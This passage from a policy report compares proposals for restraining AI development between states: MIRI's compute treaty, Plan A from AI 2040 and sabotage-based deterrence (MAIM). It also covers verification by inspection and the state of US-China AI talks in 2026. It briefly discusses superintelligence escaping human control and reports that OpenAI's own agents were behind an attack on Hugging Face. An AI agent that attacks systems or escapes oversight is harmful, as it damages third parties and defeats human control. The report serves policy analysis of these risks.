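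Inspectors could look at what people ask the models to do, but this would expose private conversations and company secrets. Baker and colleagues want secure equipment to analyse such data confidentially. The equipment would still need a rule for telling AI research from other programming, and the researchers do not settle which technical rules would achieve a policy's purpose.

Automation also weakens the methods that are ready now. If N people know about a violation and each independently reports it with probability w, the chance of at least one report is 1 − (1 − w)^N. When w is 2 per cent, a secret project with 200 staff has a 98 per cent chance of being reported. If ten people and AI agents can do the same work, the chance falls to 18 per cent. Scher and colleagues expect limits on research to be enforceable partly because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary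 skills, but a state that automated most of the research would need few of them.

### Three designs

Proposals for restraint between states differ in how much AI progress they would allow and in whether they need an agreement. Three of the most developed are MIRI's draft treaty, the "Plan A" in AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, and the sabotage-based deterrence that Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025).

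| | MIRI's treaty | Plan A | Deterrence by sabotage |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it restrains | Large training runs and research towards superintelligence | Runaway intelligence explosions | A rival's bid for dominance, especially through fully automated research |
| Who must agree | The United States and China first, then nearly everyone | The United States and China | Nobody at first |
| Response to a violation | Sanctions, then disruption of the project | Depends on the terms of a verified agreement | Escalating sabotage |
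| Intended delay | As long as safety requires, possibly decades | Superintelligence in 2040 instead of 2030 | Some years, until states can build a more stable arrangement |

#### MIRI's treaty

The treaty would ban training runs of more than 10^24 calculations and require approval and monitoring for those above 10^22. DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24, so nobody could train another model on that scale, though people could still use existing ones. Outside monitored sites, nobody could keep a cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025.

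An H100 can do about 2 × 10^15 low-precision calculations a second. At half that rate, which is typical for training, 16 of them would take two years to do 10^24 calculations, so cheating with a hidden cluster of that size would be slow. But Scher and colleagues estimate that better methods cut the computation needed for the same result by a factor of three each year. After three years of that, the 16 chips could match the original two-year run in about four weeks. If the computation needed halved every 4.5 months, as in Chan and colleagues' calculation, they could do it in three days.

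The treaty therefore also bans research that would make general AI more capable. Inspectors would check that permitted training used only approved methods, because an unfamiliar method would be evidence of forbidden research. Scher and colleagues also worry about sudden advances, citing an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computing needed by a factor of 7.2, about two years' normal progress at once.

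Critics object that the treaty would help authoritarian governments, because it would centralise computing and let officials track researchers. Scher and colleagues accept this danger but consider a race worse, because it could leave one to ten people in control of superintelligence. They suggest narrow powers, transparency and shared international control as safeguards. Their reply is persuasive if superintelligence would otherwise arrive soon, but if it is decades away, people would live under surveillance for years without gaining much protection.

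Timing is a more immediate problem. Scher and colleagues want AI development to stop before AI can substantially automate it, because after that inspectors would have to control how people use existing models as well as how they train new ones. They wrote this in November 2025. By Anthropic's own rating, Claude was leading about a quarter of the company's research in August 2026. A treaty signed now might already need the more invasive controls that their proposal was meant to avoid.

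#### Plan A

In *AI 2040*, the United States and China agree to prevent a runaway intelligence explosion and check each other's compliance. They use the extra decade to work on alignment and to spread the technology's power more widely. AI still advances quickly. The economy roughly doubles every year, and by the mid-2030s only 8 per cent of Americans do paid work. People would have more time to oversee AI design than in an unrestricted race, but would have to cope with faster social change than anyone has experienced.

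One argument for letting a large AI industry continue is that a secret project would then gain less. If legal projects had ten million chips, a hidden stock of 100,000 would be only 1 per cent as large. Scher and colleagues reject this reasoning, arguing that the danger depends on the number of unmonitored chips, whatever their share of the total. The disagreement is about which danger matters more. A hidden project's military advantage depends on how it compares with other projects, but a superintelligence that escaped human control could be catastrophic even if a relatively small project built it.

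Plan A's main weakness is that it relies on decisive action by two governments that compete over the technology. The AI Futures Project answers that the scenario is a recommendation, not a prediction, and is plausible enough to aim for. *A short summary of AI 2040* praises the plan but says its length will put off people who ought to read it. The project had left out a summary because it wanted to work through the details step by step. Doing so can show whether the parts of the plan fit together, but it provides little evidence that either government would adopt it.

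#### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang's *Superintelligence Strategy* predicts that no great power would let a rival gain overwhelming superiority through AI. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* notes that people can reasonably doubt this prediction. If the prediction is right, states would threaten to sabotage each other's most dangerous projects, first by covertly interfering with training runs and eventually by attacking data centres. *Superintelligence Strategy* calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

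In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) say the clearest reason for sabotage would be an "intelligence recursion", meaning fully autonomous AI research. They explicitly exclude research in which AI assists people. This trigger, like the red line agreed in Beijing, would therefore not cover Anthropic's current use of AI to speed up its research.

Wildeford, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, objects that nuclear deterrence has a clear trigger, a nuclear attack, while MAIM does not. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* similarly argues that stable deterrence requires a clearly communicated red line and a credible threat, and that MAIM does not currently meet these conditions. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that some ambiguity can help. American generals have indicated that they might respond to a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons, and no rival has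 tested how destructive it would have to be.

A harder objection comes from Iskander Rehman and colleagues, whom Hendrycks and Khoja quote. A state that gives in to the threat loses its AI programme, and a state that ignores it and suffers sabotage also loses its programme, so it might as well continue. Suppose success is worth V, sabotage works with probability s, and a sabotaged state suffers an extra cost K. Compared with giving up, continuing pays whenever

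(1 − s)V > sK.

If K is zero, a state expects to gain by continuing its project unless sabotage is certain to work. Hendrycks and Khoja in effect answer that K is large, because the state would have to spend heavily on protecting its project, and its refusal to negotiate would reveal hostile intentions and invite harsher measures. They add that MAIM would still be useful even if it only slowed a determined rival and pushed it towards safer methods.

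*Against racing to AGI* (2025) agrees that deterrence could slow AI but finds it implausible that it would halt progress permanently. It also warns of military escalation. If states protected their projects well against cyberattacks and other sabotage, they could threaten each other only with missiles. Hendrycks and Khoja therefore advise states not to protect AI projects in ways that rivals might see as a drastic escalation. This advice conflicts with the strong security that most domestic safety proposals demand, because much of the security that prevents theft also prevents sabotage.

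Researchers also disagree about how quickly an intelligence recursion would happen. David Abecassis, one of the treaty's authors, argues that it might take only days or weeks, too little time for rivals to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja say most projections give months or years, and Chan and colleagues' figure of 17 months to a tenfold speed-up falls within that range. But a rival would have to notice the recursion before it could respond, and METR needed eleven weeks to assess Anthropic's acceleration even with the company's help. A foreign intelligence service that had broken into the company's systems might see more than METR did, but it could also mistake ordinary progress for a recursion and attack without cause.

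### Where US-China talks stand

The United States and China have agreed to talk about AI, but not to limit it. They announced a regular dialogue and a channel for AI-related incidents after Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in September 2026. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reported that the first meeting was due by November. The United States calls it the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", but it covers AI in general, because Donald Trump's administration now uses "super intelligence" to mean all AI. According to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*, China's foreign ministry said it respected the American wording, but described the subject as the risks and benefits of AI.

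Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent set out the aims before Trump travelled to Shenzhen in November. Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary* lists them as preventing misunderstandings, sharing good ways to test advanced models, keeping human judgement in control, and setting up a direct line for serious incidents. None of these would require either country to slow its research.

Trump and Xi met on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed people should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, while the Chinese state news agency Xinhua reported that Xi had called for AI to remain under human control (Rediff, *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations*, 2026). VOA, the American government's broadcaster, notes in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* that the understanding did not appear in any written statement. The understanding also concerns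 the use of AI in war, so it would not restrict how either country designs new systems.

In Shenzhen, Trump also said the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" superintelligence. He called the technology "almost completely good" but said people had to watch it carefully. In the payoff table's terms, he seems to value winning highly and to consider the shared cost D low. An agreement needs the most reliable verification in that case.

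The incident channel is a more modest goal. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the consultant Paul Triolo says each government would need to make its own companies report serious incidents, and the two would then have to agree on which ones to share. A likely example is an AI agent that breaks into websites in the other country. No such channel could have carried a warning about the Hugging Face attack until OpenAI realised its own agents were responsible.

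Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, told a panel that the September results might already be close to the most that U.S.-China relations allow, because China is near enough to the lead to believe it can catch up. The talks could still prepare for a larger agreement. Scher and colleagues want their treaty to begin with transparency and confidence-building. A working channel would need companies to report incidents and officials who can interpret them.

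Trade might also give both sides a reason to accept verification. Bessent said the United States would keep restricting sales of advanced chips to China. Baker and colleagues suggest that if the United States could check how foreign buyers used such chips, it could replace broad bans with narrower controls. China would get more chips and American companies would get more customers, but China would have to accept monitoring equipment in its data centres. A mutual limit on AI research would require the United States to accept such equipment in its data centres too.
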